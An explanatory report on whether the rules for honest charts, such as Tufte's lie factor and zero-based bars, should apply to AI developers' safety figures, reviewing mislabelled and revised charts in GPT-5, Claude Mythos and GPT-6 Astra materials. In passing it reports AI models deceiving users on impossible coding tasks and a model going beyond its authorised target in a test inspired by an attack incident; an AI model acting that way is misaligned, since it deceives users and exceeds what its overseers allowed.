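# Should the rules for honest charts govern the safety figures that AI developers show to boards and regulators?

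## What are the rules for honest charts, and which AI safety figures are in question?

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous abilities and unsafe behaviour before release, and often afterwards. A test may measure how often a model explains how to make a weapon, how often a malicious prompt gets past its safeguards, or how well it finds flaws in other people's software. The people who decide whether a model can continue training, be released or stay on the market usually read summaries rather than the raw results. Here, *safety figure* means any chart, scorecard, dashboard panel or summary table that reports AI safety test results.

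Engineers, statisticians and designers have been writing rules for honest charts for more than a century, with factories, newspapers and laboratories in mind. These rules, the *graphical-integrity conventions*, are meant to make a chart's visual impression match its data. Whether they should also govern AI developers' safety figures depends partly on what the rules are, and they vary more than their reputation suggests.

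### Where the conventions come from

In the 1910s the American Society of Mechanical Engineers invited other national associations to help set standards for charts. Statisticians, economists, chemists, psychologists, accountants and the Census Bureau sent members to a joint committee under the engineer Willard C. Brinton. Its preliminary report, *Joint Committee on Standards for Graphic Presentation* (Brinton, Ayres and colleagues, 1915), contained 17 suggestions. Several concern basic layout, such as running the diagram from left to right. Others are early versions of today's rules. Designers should show quantities by length, because readers are more likely to misinterpret areas and volumes. A curve's scale should include zero "whenever practicable", and the diagram should have a visible break where zero will not fit. The data should appear in the chart or in a table beside it, and the title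 should be complete. The committee's model title, for a chart of one plant's aluminium castings, came with a note that the figures left out sales of scrap.

The Census Bureau had drawn up its own list in February of the same year. *Data visualization rules, 1915* (2014), a post on the historian's blog Sapping Attention, reproduces it from the National Archives. Two decades later, Howard Funkhouser credited the joint committee's report with "a wide circulation and influence", as quoted on the design site Info We Trust. In 1932 the American Standards Association approved a recommended practice for engineering charts, which was advisory, like the Census Bureau's list and the committee's report. *Engineering and Scientific Charts for Lantern Slides* included extracts from it for people preparing slides.

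The journalist Darrell Huff shifted the focus from drawing charts well to deceiving people with them. In *How to Lie with Statistics* (1954), he drew a rise from 20 to 22 billion dollars on a scale that began at zero, which made the rise look modest. He then cut off the bottom of the scale so that the same rise filled the frame, and called this second version the "gee-whiz" graph.

Most people now cite the rules that the political scientist Edward Tufte set out in *The Visual Display of Quantitative Information* (2001; first published in 1983). The book gives six principles. Sizes on the page should be proportional to the numbers. Labels should be clear and thorough. Variation in the chart should come from the data, not the design. Sums of money over time should be adjusted for inflation. A chart should use no more varying dimensions than the data have. Nobody should quote data out of context.

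William Cleveland, a statistician at Bell Laboratories, ran experiments with Robert McGill in which people judged quantities from different kinds of mark. They judged positions along a common scale more accurately than lengths, and lengths more accurately than areas. Cleveland drew on such findings for the advice in *The Elements of Graphing Data* (1985).

The list of known faults has since grown. *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations* (Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2025) cites catalogues of more than 70 ways in which real charts mislead. It also reports scores from two earlier tests of human readers, which mostly used invented data. People answered 80% and 89% of the questions correctly when the charts were sound, and 39% and 49% when the charts were misleading. So bad charts do harm in general, but these averages are weak evidence for any single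 rule.

### The rules in plain words

Without the housekeeping, the conventions come to six rules.

1. Draw sizes in proportion to the numbers. A designer who shows a price by the height of an oil barrel, and widens the barrel as it grows, breaks this rule, because the area of the drawing rises much faster than the price.
2. Start bars at zero.
3. Label the axes, the units and the thing counted. One of the main measures on OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025), a public dashboard, bore the name "not_unsafe". It checks that an answer contains nothing unsafe, so a high score is good. A hurried reader could easily take it the other way round.
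4. Compare like with like. Tufte's principle about inflation is a special case: a 1979 dollar bought less than a 1972 dollar, so a chart of nominal prices changes its unit from left to right. A safety test that gets harder between one model and the next has the same effect.
5. Show uncertainty.
6. Disclose what the chart leaves out. Tufte's example is a chart of traffic deaths in Connecticut in 1955 and 1956, before and after a police crackdown on speeding. Deaths fell. With more years and the neighbouring states added, the fall looks much less like the work of the police, because deaths fell next door as well.

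The rule on uncertainty has less precedent than the others. None of Tufte's six principles mentions uncertainty, and the 1915 committee's closest recommendation was to mark each separate observation on a curve. Cleveland gave uncertainty more attention and wanted designers to say what their error bars stood for, since the same bar can mean several things.

Two of those meanings matter for safety tests. The *standard error* is the typical amount by which an estimate would vary if someone repeated the test on new samples. A *95% confidence interval* is a range made by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. Suppose a model gives an unsafe answer to 20 of 400 test prompts. Its *failure rate*, the share of test cases in which it did the unsafe thing, is 5%. The standard error is about 1.1 percentage points. The usual approximation, two standard errors either way, gives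 an interval of roughly 3% to 7%, which a bar at 5% does not show without an error bar.

### The lie factor

Tufte turned the rule on proportion into a number:

lie factor = size of the effect as drawn ÷ size of the effect in the data

A faithful chart has a lie factor of 1. Tufte treats anything above 1.05 or below 0.95 as substantial distortion, and reports that factors of two to five are not uncommon in print.

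If two models score 69 and 75 out of 100 on a safety test, and a designer draws the scores as bars on an axis that starts at 65, the bars are 4 and 10 units high. The drawn rise is (10 − 4) ÷ 4, or 150%, while the real rise is (75 − 69) ÷ 69, or 8.7%. Dividing the drawn rise by the real rise gives a lie factor of about 17. Changing only the start of the axis can therefore distort an ordinary bar chart more than Tufte's own "extreme example", which had a lie factor of 14.8. That example was a newspaper drawing of fuel-economy standards, with a road receding to the horizon, in which a 53% increase became a 783% increase in the length of a line.

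If the lower score is *a* and the baseline is *c*, the higher score cancels out and the lie factor is *a* ÷ (*a* − *c*), which here is 69 ÷ 4, or about 17. The distortion depends only on how close the baseline is to the top of the shorter bar. With a lower score of 69, a baseline of about 3.3 is enough to pass Tufte's limit of 1.05, so his limit effectively requires bars to start at zero.

The lie factor compares ink with data and does not directly measure what readers conclude, so a factor of 17 does not mean that readers think the improvement is 17 times too large. Tufte chose ink because perception varies with the person and the setting. The perceived area of a circle, for instance, grows more slowly than its real area, by an amount that differs between people. Printed values above the bars may help readers, although Tufte rejects that defence and compares it to lying in one place because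 one has told the truth in another.

Calculating a lie factor also requires someone to choose what counts as the effect in the data, a difficulty that matters more for safety tests than for fuel economy. If 69 and 75 are percentages of safe answers, the failure rates are 31% and 25%, so the same results can be described as an 8.7% rise in safe answers or a 19% fall in unsafe ones.

### Why bars need zero and lines often do not

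The central argument of FlowingData's *Bar Chart Baselines Start at Zero* is that readers judge a bar's value by its length. If the bottom of the bar is cut off, its length no longer represents the value. On the axis that starts at 65, the bar for a score of 69 is only four units long.

A line chart, by contrast, places points along a scale and connects them to show the pattern. Visualising Data's *The little of visualisation design* (2018) draws this contrast in discussing a BBC chart of the pound against the dollar. Removing the lower part of the scale leaves every point at its correct value, and the same is true of separate dots.

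Authorities disagree about whether line charts should include zero. The 1915 committee wanted them to do so where practicable. In a 1939 passage quoted in Info We Trust's *Tear Up Your Baseline*, Brinton said a designer should never omit the zero line when the interest lies in the relative amount of change between points on a curve. In *baseline for amount scale*, a thread on Tufte's website, Holm (2001) noted that some charts in Tufte's own book did not start at zero and asked how he chose a baseline. Tufte replied that a time series should generally use a baseline "that shows the data not the zero point", and that Huff's book "is wrong on this point". He recommended showing more data along the horizontal axis to provide context. Another reader in the thread gave the example of a patient's temperature, where a chart starting at zero would make a fever hard to see.

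A better-known case comes from the statistician John Tukey, and JMP, a maker of statistical software, has redrawn it. Lord Rayleigh found that nitrogen taken from the air was very slightly heavier than nitrogen made from chemical compounds. The two look equal when their weights are drawn as bars starting at zero, but they form separate clusters on a scale fitted to the data. The gap between them led to the discovery of argon and to a Nobel Prize.

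Nightingale's *The Lie Factor and the Baseline Paradox* points out an inconsistency in Tufte's advice. Redrawing truncated bars as a line on the same axis doesn't change the lie factor when it is calculated from heights above the axis. Applied rigidly, the measure would therefore forbid the baselines that Tufte recommends for time series. The sensible reading is that the lie factor applies only to marks whose size represents the value, so it rules out truncated bars but not points on a truncated axis. Truncated lines can still be unfair, because slopes steepen as the axis covers a smaller range. Google's *Visualization traps*, a guide for machine-learning practitioners, warns that the ratio of height to width can make a small change look large or a large one look small, and adds that charts have "no hard and fast rules". How much truncated axes mislead people is a question for experiments.

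A *logarithmic scale* shows equal ratios as equal distances, so 1 to 10 takes as much room as 10 to 100. It has no zero, so a bar has no natural place to start, but the scale can be used for points and lines. The 1915 committee allowed such scales and asked only that they begin and end at a power of ten.

### The safety figures at issue

Most public safety figures appear in *system cards*, the reports that developers publish with a model to describe its capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. These reports vary widely in form. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, compared eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Anthropic's card for Claude 4 ran to 124 pages. Google split its case for Gemini 3 Pro between a short model card, a separate risk report and a supplement on methods, so a reader who saw only the card got the conclusion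 without most of the evidence. Meta's report on its Muse Spark model gave results from before and after the company added safeguards, with scorecards and confidence intervals.

A table in a system card can be accurate and still carry almost no information. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI said that its recent models perform "close to perfectly" on the standard test for disallowed content, and that the test is no longer useful for detecting small changes. The card still reports the results in a table, but the warning is in the prose, where someone who looks only at the numbers will miss it.

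Dashboards, unlike system cards, are meant to stay up to date. OpenAI launched its Safety Evaluations Hub in May 2025 to share results such as hallucination rates, which measure how often a model states falsehoods (Engadget, *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*). The hub let visitors compare models on four kinds of test: disallowed content, "jailbreaks" (prompts that try to get round a model's safety training), hallucinations, and whether a model follows the right instructions when instructions conflict. On one of the jailbreak tests, the score covered only the most effective tenth of attack techniques for each prompt. This is a demanding measure, but its label, "goodness@0.1", is opaque without the explanation. OpenAI described the hub as a "subset" of its tests and a "snapshot", which followed the rule on disclosing omissions, at least in the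 text around the figures.

OpenAI's public safety site has since moved from comparisons between models to separate documents for each model or update. In late November 2026, the front page of *Deployment safety* listed system cards and addenda, including separate entries for GPT-6 Cyber and an October update to GPT-6 Luna. Anyone who wants to follow a failure rate across several releases has to collect it from these documents and check that the test stayed the same.

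Risk-level scorecards compress results much further. The developer sorts its results into domains such as cybersecurity or biological weapons and gives each domain a grade. OpenAI's scorecard for GPT-4o, released in 2024, rated the model "medium" overall because it rated persuasion medium and everything else low. Samadi (2026) reviewed the results behind the persuasion rating in *Reading Tables in AI Safety Reports*. The model's written arguments were not more persuasive overall than those of professional human writers, but did better in three of twelve comparisons. Its voice did not meaningfully add to the risk. The scorecard reduced these results to one grade, and under its policy at the time, OpenAI would not release a model that scored above "medium" until safeguards had brought the score back down. This kind of scorecard has no axis to inspect, so readers need to check how the developer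 got from the results to the grade, and the *threshold*, which is the level of capability or risk at which a developer or a law requires further safeguards or a halt.

Risk reports are longer and argue a case. Anthropic wrote its first under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities. The report assesses how much catastrophic risk Anthropic's systems pose, given their capabilities and the safeguards against misuse. One table compares two models on chemical and biological weapons. As Samadi notes, its rows mix a controlled trial, the judgements of expert testers and scores on virology tasks, which have no common unit. The conventions for honest charts were written for quantities, and they offer little guidance on a table that includes expert judgements.

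The *Model Report* is the safety document that signatories of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI send to the European AI Office. It must justify in detail the developer's judgment that the model's risks are acceptable. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that signatories have to publish at most a summary, and only under limited conditions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the Model Report and the "transparency report" required by California law as one kind of document, whose details may also appear in system cards. Figures from a single set of tests may therefore reach several audiences.

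Some summaries contain no figure. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra consists of seven numbered points for general readers. One reports that the model received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The overview does not give the two counts, so a reader cannot tell whether the flags fell from two thousand to one thousand or from ten to five. Prose like this falls outside the definition of a safety figure, so developers could easily avoid rules that covered only charts by reporting their results in prose.

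### Who reads them, and what each reader can decide

The readers with the most direct power are *safety boards*: company boards, board committees and internal panels that approve or advise on the training or release of a model. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses risk levels and safeguards and makes recommendations to the company's leaders. The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above that group and, according to OpenAI (2025), can delay a release until the company has resolved safety concerns. The committee depends on what others bring to it, and OpenAI says company leadership briefs it on the safety evaluations for major releases. When OpenAI announced the committee's independence, it named four members: a professor of machine learning as chair, the chief executive of Quora, a retired general and a former general counsel of Sony. Most of them have no professional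 reason to know what "goodness@0.1" means.

Besides its board, Anthropic has a second body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, both must approve a risk report when the decision to go ahead rests partly on a "marginal" assessment of how much risk the company adds to what other developers already create. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to ask for an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic must brief it regularly.

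Among public authorities, the European AI Office has the broadest powers. It is part of the European Commission, which can demand information from a developer, evaluate a model itself and, as a last resort, order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. State authorities in the United States have narrower powers. California's attorney general can seek civil penalties when a developer breaks the state's transparency law, but the state does not license releases. Government testing bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, cannot forbid a release. Unlike most readers of safety figures, they also produce their own results. In its entry for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI said that tests with the British and American bodies inform its review of models, and that it reports the findings in system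 cards where it can.

Companies rarely publish board papers, so outsiders mostly don't know what a safety board sees when it makes a decision and have to rely on published figures instead. Statements from two developers give some support for doing so. OpenAI wrote that it used the tests on its hub internally as "one part" of its decisions on safety and deployment, and Meta presented its Muse Spark report as the evidence that had informed the launch. But a board may see fuller tables than the public does, with the error bars left in, or only a single slide with a green box on it. Samadi observes that the evidence most critical to a decision often stays inside the company. A fault in a published chart is therefore evidence of how a developer presents safety results, but only weak evidence that a particular board was misled.

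### Three separate questions

Arguments about charts often mix up three questions. One is whether the rules are sound, meaning that people judge the data better when a designer follows them. Answering this requires experiments on readers, and the results may differ from rule to rule.

Another question is whether rules that are sound in general suit safety data. Suppose two models give safe answers to 98% and 99% of dangerous prompts. Honest bars drawn from zero would be almost the same height, with a lie factor of exactly 1. Yet the first model fails twice as often as the second, and if millions of people use it, that difference may be what the board most needs to see.

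The last question is whether anyone should make the rules compulsory, and answering yes to the other two does not settle it. Tufte believed in his principles, but he called an earlier generation's attempts to construct more "graphical standards" a "hopeless effort to end all distortions". Somebody could hold that every safety chart ought to start its bars at zero and still doubt that a regulator should be the one to check. Conversely, a regulator might have good reason to impose a fairly arbitrary format so that figures from different developers can be compared.

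## What has gone wrong in AI developers' published charts?

Since 2025, readers and reporters have caught AI developers publishing bars of the wrong height, captions that reversed a result, charts that named the wrong model and benchmark scores that changed within hours of going online. Only some of these faults concern safety tests, and the developers left some of the faults unexplained.

### Bars that did not match their numbers

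OpenAI presented GPT-5 in a livestream on August 7, 2025. One slide compared how often GPT-5 and its predecessor, o3, deceived people, including on impossible coding tasks. The slide listed a "coding deception" rate of 50.0% for GPT-5 and 47.4% for o3. But PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* pointed out that o3's bar was roughly three times as tall as GPT-5's.

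The lie factor measures the mismatch by dividing the size of an effect as drawn by its size in the data. From o3 to GPT-5, the printed rate rises by 2.6 points, or 5.5%, while the bar shrinks by about two-thirds, which gives a lie factor of about −12. A negative value means that the chart shows the change in the wrong direction, here an increase drawn as a decrease. The sign matters more than the size because the size depends on which model one starts from. From GPT-5 to o3, the printed rate falls by 5.2% and the bar triples, which gives about −38.

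The bars were right. OpenAI later posted a revised chart that put GPT-5's rate at 16.5%, which PC Gamer noted fits the bar heights in the video. The printed 50.0% was about three times the corrected figure, and using the corrected figure brings the lie factor close to 1. A lie factor calculated from the numbers on a chart can therefore show that the numbers and the drawing disagree, but not which is wrong. This slide misled people who read the label, but not those who only glanced at the bars. Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for 'Mega Chart Screwup' from GPT-5 Launch* added to the confusion by reporting that the graphs made the model look better at avoiding deception than it was.

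In *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), OpenAI wrote that GPT-5, when reasoning, was less deceptive than o3 "across the board". That cannot be true if GPT-5's rate was 50.0% and o3's was 47.4%. Another pair of bars on the same slide was correct. When OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about images, o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, against 9% for GPT-5.

The livestream's other faulty slide had the opposite problem, with correct numbers but wrong bars. It showed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. FlowingData observed that the bar for o3's 69.1% was the same height as the bar for the 30.8% of GPT-4o, an older model. The lie factor there is zero, because the bars showed no difference between two different scores. Landymore reports in *GPT-5 Launch Demo Plagued With Catastrophically Dumb Errors* that a bar for GPT-5 at 52.8% was nearly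 twice as tall as o3's. GPT-5's score was 24% lower but its bar was almost 100% taller, which gives a lie factor of about −4. These mistakes flattered the new model, but they concerned its coding skill rather than its safety.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the episode a "mega chart screwup". He wrote on Reddit that the company had botched the bars overnight and that "on another slide we screwed up numbers", which matches the errors on each slide. He explained that "people were working late and were very tired". VentureBeat reported that he said the launch post and the system card had been accurate all along, but Tech.co and Landymore wrote that OpenAI had corrected the charts in the post. By either account, the faulty slides stayed in the video.

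Some observers also wondered whether OpenAI had left inconvenient tasks out of its SWE-bench runs. OpenAI disclosed in a note to its post that the runs used a fixed set of 477 of the test's 500 tasks, which it had validated on its own systems. GPT-5's best score was 74.9%, just ahead of the 74.5% that Anthropic had reported for Claude Opus 4.1. If GPT-5 had failed all 23 missing tasks, its score out of 500 would have been about 71.5%. If it had solved them all, the score would have been about 76.1%. The 0.4-point lead might therefore have disappeared on the full test.

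### Captions that reversed the result

The slides were launch material. An error is more serious in a system card, and in April 2026 Anthropic published a system card with two reversed captions. The card describes Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports a test of whether models resist false premises. The testers invented a concept or a piece of research, then asked models directly whether it existed and indirectly with a question that assumed it did, such as how people apply it. Anthropic counted a model as dishonest if it rejected the premise when asked directly but accepted it when asked indirectly. The figure showing the results is captioned "Dishonesty rate", and its tallest bar, at 80.0%, is for Mythos Preview. But the text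 below the figure calls Mythos Preview "the most consistent model" and the most likely to push back.

A reader of the card noticed the clash. To check it, the reader uploaded the document to an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, and asked whether any of the plots had problems. The model flagged the "dishonesty" figure first. It also flagged a figure two pages later, captioned "Hallucination rate", which showed what models do when a user asks them to run a tool they do not have or refers to a missing attachment.

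The second figure has the same fault. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a page on a third-party wiki about the card, gives Mythos Preview's bar values as 84.8% for missing tools and 93.8% for missing context. But according to the card's text, Mythos Preview had the lowest hallucination rate in both settings. Anthropic also warns in the text that Opus 4.6's rate is unusually high because the company picked prompts on which that model tended to hallucinate, yet Opus 4.6's bar for missing tools is only 26.0%. The bars are consistent with the text if they show how often models did *not* hallucinate.

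Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, gives Mythos Preview "non-hallucination" rates of 85% and 94% on the two hallucination tests. It labels the false-premise results "Honesty rate". The April data were therefore almost certainly sound, and the captions were the wrong way round.

Anthropic revised the April card one day after publishing it. The change log lists two corrected model names, a quotation removed because it came from a different model, clearer naming for an internal index and updated findings from an outside research group. It doesn't mention either caption. The log of the companion risk report, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), records wording changes and new page numbers two days later, but no changes to figures.

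Someone who looked only at the two figures would have concluded that Anthropic's newest model was dishonest four times out of five and made things up even more often. The error made the company look worse, so it is hard to see as spin. It would still be a bad mistake in a board's papers, because a stretched axis only exaggerates a finding, while a reversed label gives the reader the opposite of it. The reader who reported the captions also worried that other people and future AI models would pick up the numbers without the text that contradicts them.

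A note saying whether high or low scores are better might have prevented the mistake. The next figure in the April card, on how often models refuse to help with safety research, carries the note "Lower numbers are generally better". The two reversed captions have no such note. Anyone adding one to match the captions would have had to write "lower is better" under a chart in which the best model had the tallest bar. These notes matter more because high scores are good in some of Anthropic's charts and bad in others. In April, Anthropic reported MASK, which tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure, as an honesty rate. In June it reported the same test as a lying rate, directly after the false-premise figures, where high scores are good, though the MASK caption did say that lower is better.

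### The wrong model's name

Anthropic published the June card on the 9th and revised it on the 11th. Among other corrections, it changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures for three tests of coding and office automation.

The two names belong to one underlying model in two configurations. Mythos 5 goes to vetted partners. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards, which pass requests in fields such as cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Where the safeguards don't apply, the two configurations score about the same, so the wrong name on a chart of coding scores probably misled nobody about anything important. The same error on a chart of cybersecurity scores would have mattered a good deal, because a regulator who mixed up the names would be wrong about what the public can use. Mythos 5 is far better than Opus 4.8 at developing exploits, whereas Fable 5 performs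 much like Opus 4.8.

The June log is more useful than no log, but some entries are more detailed than others. The entry for a test in which models run a vending business includes both the old wording, that Fable 5 did best at "max effort", and the corrected wording, "high effort". The entry for another figure mentions only "a minor error" in the description, so a reader would need the earlier version to find out what the error was.

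### Scores that changed after publication

OpenAI published its launch post for GPT-6 Astra shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on September 3, 2026, withdrew it, and republished it later that afternoon with some numbers changed. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reconstructed the changes from archived snapshots of the page. GPT-5.6 Sol is Astra's predecessor, and Fable 5.1 is Anthropic's model.

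| Measure | First version | After republication | Evening of September 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| ExploitBench (internal version), Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% |

Astra's score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, stayed at 97.6% throughout, but its lead over Fable 5.1 doubled from 9.8 points to 19.6 and then fell to 14.6. Not every change helped OpenAI, since the revised post raised two Anthropic models' scores on a test of medical knowledge.

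OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. It said it had made fixes so that the post would give its best estimate of how the available model performs. It also said that the post's withdrawal had nothing to do with the figures, but would not give the reason.

Noise of a few points matters much more for a hallucination rate of 4.2% than for a score of 83%. The revision cut Astra's rate from 4.2% to 2%, or from about a third of Sol's rate to about a fifth, although the gap between the models narrowed from 8 points to 7.4. Whether chance could explain Astra's drop depends on the number of questions. With 400 questions, a 95% confidence interval around 4.2% would run from about 2.2% to 6.2%, and with 5,000 from about 3.6% to 4.8%. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers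 at Stanford, told Forlini that the system card does not include the number of questions.

The ExploitBench figure raises a different problem, because the test measures skill at cyberattacks and a high score is therefore also a warning. OpenAI said it might restore Sol's 5.5% because the 11.5% came from a level of reasoning it does not sell. That is a sensible choice for customers, but the higher number may be the relevant one for someone judging how dangerous a model could be. A disclaimer in the post did describe the scores as "the maximum at any effort".

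The most widely repeated comparison from the launch broke the rule about comparing like with like. On ARC-AGI-3, a test in which models have to work out unfamiliar games, Astra's 99.9% circulated beside Sol's 7.8%. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the two scores came from different harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its memory. Sol ran in the standard harness of ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, and Astra ran in one supplied by OpenAI. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still about eight times Sol's score. ARC Prize had published both of Astra's scores and a full table of its runs on launch day, but the 99.9% figure circulated without the table. Constantin acknowledged that her own publication had also printed the mismatched scores.

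OpenAI treated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) differently from the launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, and gave the card a public change log. The log's entries for September 9 concern safety claims. The launch post had described a test inspired by a July incident in which OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In the test, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra 0% of the time. Six days after the post, OpenAI clarified in the card how its "honeypot" test, apparently the same one, related to training and to the incident. It added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". No number changed, but anyone relying on the 0% needed to know about the caveat.

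Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that it is normal for scores to shift in the last hours before a launch. He wanted developers to report what changed about a test whenever they revise its result.

### How common are such faults?

These cases are not enough to estimate how often AI developers' charts have faults. Shortly after the GPT-5 launch, EvalEval Coalition's *The AI Evaluation Chart Crisis* (2025) listed missing error bars, truncated axes, selective reporting and missing context as common faults in AI charts. Its examples came from two launches in a single week, and it did not count how often each fault occurs. Calculating a rate would also require the total number of charts. The Mythos Preview card runs to more than 240 pages, so its two reversed captions may affect only a small share of its figures.

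The known cases were also easy to catch, because bars did not match the numbers above them, captions the text, or archived pages the live one. If Anthropic's captions had wrongly made Mythos Preview look better, consistent with the text, readers would have had no mismatch to notice. Outsiders without the underlying data will mostly miss such errors, so the published record probably understates how common they are.

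Haste is still the most likely explanation for most of the problems that came to light. Some errors made models look better and others made them look worse, and a company trying to deceive people would be unlikely to report that its new model is dishonest 80% of the time. The EvalEval Coalition argues that the same test results have to serve as marketing, release targets and risk assessments, all under time pressure. The Astra revisions are harder to judge, because rerunning a test and keeping the better result can look the same as correcting a mistake.

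None of the accounts of these cases describes a board or regulator relying on a faulty figure. The GPT-5 slides and the Astra post were public launch material, released after OpenAI had decided to release the models. The reversed captions are more closely connected to a safety decision, because Anthropic wrote that the findings in the Mythos Preview card would inform the release of later models, but the company's own staff had the correct data.

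The best-known rule, that bars start at zero, would have prevented none of these faults. The rules on proportion and labels do forbid the GPT-5 slides and the reversed captions, but somebody failed to check the finished chart against the data. There is no sign that OpenAI or Anthropic rejected those rules. None of the conventions covers a number that changes after people have read it. Such changes call for a dated record of corrections, like the ones both companies already keep for their system cards.

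## How does reading a chart to make a safety decision differ from reading a scientific paper?

The people who caught the reversed captions and the shifting Astra scores had time to compare a figure with the text around it, or one day's web page with the next. Readers of a scientific paper have that time too, and if a figure looks wrong, they can ask for the data, repeat the experiment or wait for someone else to repeat it. A safety board has to act on a figure by a deadline, and its members usually know less about the tests than the people who drew the figure.

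The closest evidence on how boards and regulators read AI safety charts comes from hospital boards, climate officials and the people who decided on a space shuttle launch. None of them was judging an AI model, so their mistakes are only a guide to those a safety board might make.

### Little time, little training, no data

English hospital boards oversee patient safety largely through charts prepared by their staff, and the boards publish their meeting papers. Schmidtke, Poots and colleagues (2017), in *Considering chance in quality and safety performance measures*, collected one board paper from each of 30 randomly chosen hospital trusts, the public bodies that run National Health Service hospitals. The median paper was 148 pages long, and the longest was 456. The median number of charts was 39.5, so a director who spent two minutes on each would need about 80 minutes.

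Scientists can usually assume that readers of their papers know the methods of the field, but nobody can assume that of a safety board. Knowing the subject does not guarantee that someone will read a chart correctly, either. *When IPCC graphs can foster or bias understanding* (Fischer, van den Broek and colleagues, 2020) reports a test of 110 people who worked on climate issues for governments and other organisations in 54 countries, along with 33 junior German diplomats. The participants read two figures from a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate science for governments, and answered a multiple-choice question about each with the figure still in front of them.

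In one figure, higher values meant more harm to health, and 76% of the climate officials answered correctly. The other figure showed how often extreme heat would return in each region. Lower bars meant more frequent heat, and only 41% of the officials answered correctly. Of all 143 participants, 59 chose northern Europe as the region with the most frequent heat extremes, but it had the highest bars and was the least affected. Participants were still highly confident in their answers.

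The direction of the bars may not explain the whole gap, because the second figure was also more complex, and only about a tenth of the invited officials completed the survey. Still, many of the respondents, whose work involves climate policy, read the figure backwards. Readers could easily make the same mistake with Anthropic's system cards, where high bars are good on one page and bad on the next.

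The IPCC shows its figures to readers before publication. The design agency Soapbox describes this process for one report in *Complex data visualisations for the IPCC*. Delegates from member countries reviewed the drafts, and government representatives then discussed the figures with the scientists for two weeks before approving them. Researchers at the University of Southern California led a separate study of three draft graphics. One, on greenhouse gas emissions, drew mixed responses, and PreventionWeb reports that it was the only one of the three that the IPCC revised for its report. The researchers' checklist for better figures, in *Climate change graphics are important—make them simple, say experts* (2024), includes getting feedback from the audience. An AI developer could get some of this feedback with little effort by showing two directors a draft chart and asking them what it means.

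A director also has little chance to check the data behind a chart. Schmidtke and colleagues wanted to redraw a comparison from the board papers to show the role of chance, but couldn't because the papers left out the sample sizes. The two Stanford researchers who looked for the number of questions behind Astra's hallucination rate had the same problem.

### An author with a stake in the answer

A board gets most of its figures from the managers whose work it oversees. Duckett, in *Abstracts from the Patient Classification Systems International (PCSI) Conference*, describes a 2012 survey of hospital boards in Victoria, Australia. Nearly all respondents believed that care at their own service was at least as good and as safe as at the typical service in the state. It is unlikely that they were all right, unless a few very bad services lowered the average. Duckett concludes that managers were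 giving boards inadequate information.

Managers at an AI company have reputations to protect, as hospital managers do, but they also have a product to sell and competitors who may release theirs first. Scientists have careers to protect too, but peer reviewers usually read their figures before publication, and other laboratories can contradict them afterwards. Anyone who contradicts a system card usually does so after the model is on the market.

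### A yes-or-no choice with unequal costs

A board has to say yes or no, often by reference to a threshold, whereas a scientific paper can end by calling for more research. The board's two possible errors also differ in severity. Releasing a dangerous model may lead to a serious cyberattack or something worse, while delaying a safe one means that the company loses revenue and the public waits for a useful product.

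Suppose a developer's threshold is a 7% failure rate. Model A fails on 20 of 400 test prompts (5%), and Model B fails on 300 of 5,000 (6%). A looks safer on a bar chart, but its true rate is much less certain because its test was much smaller. If every failure rate was equally plausible before the test, there is about a 6.5% chance that A's true rate is above 7%, compared with about 0.25% for B.

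Suppose also that releasing a model above the threshold causes a loss of 100 units, and delaying a model below it causes a loss of 1 unit. The expected loss from releasing a model is then 100 times the chance that it is above the threshold. The expected loss from delaying it is the chance that it is below the threshold.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Measured failure rate | 5% | 6% |
| Chance that the true rate is above 7% | 6.5% | 0.25% |
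| Expected cost of release | 6.5 | 0.25 |
| Expected cost of delay | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The board should delay A and release B, although A has the better score. If both errors cost the same, it should release both models, because each is probably below the threshold. In general, a board should delay a model when the chance that it is above the threshold exceeds

cost of delaying a safe model ÷ (cost of delaying a safe model + cost of releasing a dangerous one)

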